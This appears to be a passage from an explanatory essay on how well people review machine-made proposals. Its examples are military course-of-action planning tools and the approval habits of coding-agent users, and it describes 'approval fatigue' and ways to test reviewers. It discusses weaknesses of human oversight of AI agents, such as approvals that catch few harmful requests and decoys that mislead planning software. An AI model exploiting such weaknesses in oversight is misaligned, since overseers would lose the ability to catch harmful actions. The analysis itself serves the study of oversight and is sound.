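Military staffs have long prepared several alternative plans, called "courses of action", for a commander to choose from. In 2025, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, the US Air Force tested software that writes these plans. The best tool took less than a minute, and 97% of its solutions were viable and tactically valid, meaning roughly that they could work with the fuel and forces available. Human teams took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their solutions were viable.

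According to an article on the defence website War on the Rocks, however, the exercise was a two-week sprint, and the vendor of the best tool had cleaned up the data and translated written material for the software beforehand. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. The 97% figure is for the best of several tools, so it is probably a little too high (the optimizer's curse), but luck alone is unlikely to explain a 49-point gap.

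The 90% figure in some reports of the sprint, known as DASH-3, refers to speed. According to the Air Force's own account, the software made recommendations up to 90% faster than traditional methods. The 97% and 48% in the same account refer to viability, so the figures don't conflict.

Results earlier in 2025 were less impressive. That September, Major General Robert Claude described a trial in which software produced ten courses of action in about ten seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. He said some of the software's courses of action weren't viable.

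These figures measure how good the plans were, not how well people chose among them. The commanders' choices, unlike those of the oncologists in Toronto, were not checked against an independent rating. The closest thing to evidence about reviewers is the War on the Rocks article's remark that experienced operators had to catch hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some options unworkable. The article does not report how many they caught or missed.

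A high viability rate also makes the reviewers harder to test. At 97%, an officer sees about one unworkable option in every 33. To learn whether she catches nine in ten of them or six in ten, the Air Force would need a few dozen unworkable options, which means more than 1,000 reviews. It could find out much faster by planting faulty plans among the sound ones in an exercise.

The same article argues that reviewing a polished recommendation at machine speed is a different mental task from building one. The flight-planning experiment supports this, since pilots who sketched their routes noticed risks while drawing that other pilots missed. An enemy can also use decoy formations and false signals to mislead the software, and a staff that has stopped doing its own analysis would have little to check the result against. Ten alternatives from one system would then all rely on the same false information.

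The US Army is testing a similar tool, COA-GPT, which generates courses of action and lets officers compare them. It was part of a large Army exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. According to DVIDS, the American military's media service, leaders can draw on a shared map to show the software what they intend. Drawing may help with a limitation of Krarup and colleagues' planner, whose users could ask questions only in terms the planner already had. The Army says COA-GPT cuts planning from days or hours to seconds, but its account includes no results on whether officers pick better plans with the tool. Army researchers intend to study which new skills planners will need.

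Faster software helps a reviewer only if she gets some of the time it saves. If it saves a staff 18 minutes but the commander has to decide 18 minutes sooner, nobody gains time for checking. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, because AI also shortens the time available to step in (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

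### Approval habits of people who use software agents

Users of software agents approve more machine-made proposals than the other groups in this section, often dozens in an afternoon. A coding agent may show a plan before it starts and then ask permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests.

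Like the acceptance rates in the Diplomacy experiment, the 93% approval rate doesn't show whether people judged well. Suppose ten of every 1,000 requests would do harm, and users refuse 70. Those 70 could include all ten harmful requests or none of them. If users refused requests at random, they would stop only about 7% of the harmful ones. To find out how well users judged, someone would have to assess a sample of the requests independently, as the Toronto researchers did with treatment plans.

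Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also studied how users' habits change with experience. New users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. This could improve oversight by freeing their attention from harmless requests, or weaken it if they interrupt only after the damage is done. We can't tell which from these figures, because they don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. The difference also isn't necessarily due to experience, since people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

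Anthropic counted requests to approve single actions, whereas a user approves a plan once, at the start, when they may be paying more attention. But as Zhu and Cai observed, approving a plan doesn't let anyone catch an error in a later command. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

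### The argument that oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, who wrote that paper, make the broader claim that overseeing AI agents damages the abilities that overseers need. They say a user has to pursue her own goal, give permission, check accuracy and foresee side effects at once, while the agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than she can read them. After many harmless requests, she stops looking closely at what she approves, which they call "approval fatigue".

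Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more an industrial process is automated, the less practice its operator gets and the less she knows about the current state of the work. She is therefore least prepared to take over in the rare case where the machine fails. People who rely on software agents may have the same problem, and someone who has never learned the task without an agent may be even worse off, because she has no earlier skill to fall back on. If developers train later systems on the approvals of tired users, those systems may also learn to produce more poor work.

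Each step is plausible, and research on automation in other fields supports the middle ones. The evidence about AI agents is thinner, and much of it is self-reported by users. Anthropic's figures are equally consistent with approval fatigue and with a sensible division of labour. A direct test would follow the same developers for a year, occasionally plant errors in their agents' plans, and measure whether they caught fewer over time.

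In the Toronto radiotherapy research, oncologists erred by rejecting good machine plans, not by approving bad ones. They made one careful choice per patient, under their own names, with a second plan next to the first. A programmer facing her fortieth approval request of the afternoon works under none of these conditions. Approval fatigue may depend more on how often people have to decide, and on what they are shown, than on whether a machine made the plan.

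If so, asking less often should help. Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining its agent to a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can work freely without affecting anything else, cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important points, training to recognise fatigue, rotating reviewers, and procedures that maintain their skills. The Groningen clinic's manual plan for every fifth patient gives the team an alternative that the machine had no part in and keeps the planners able to make one.
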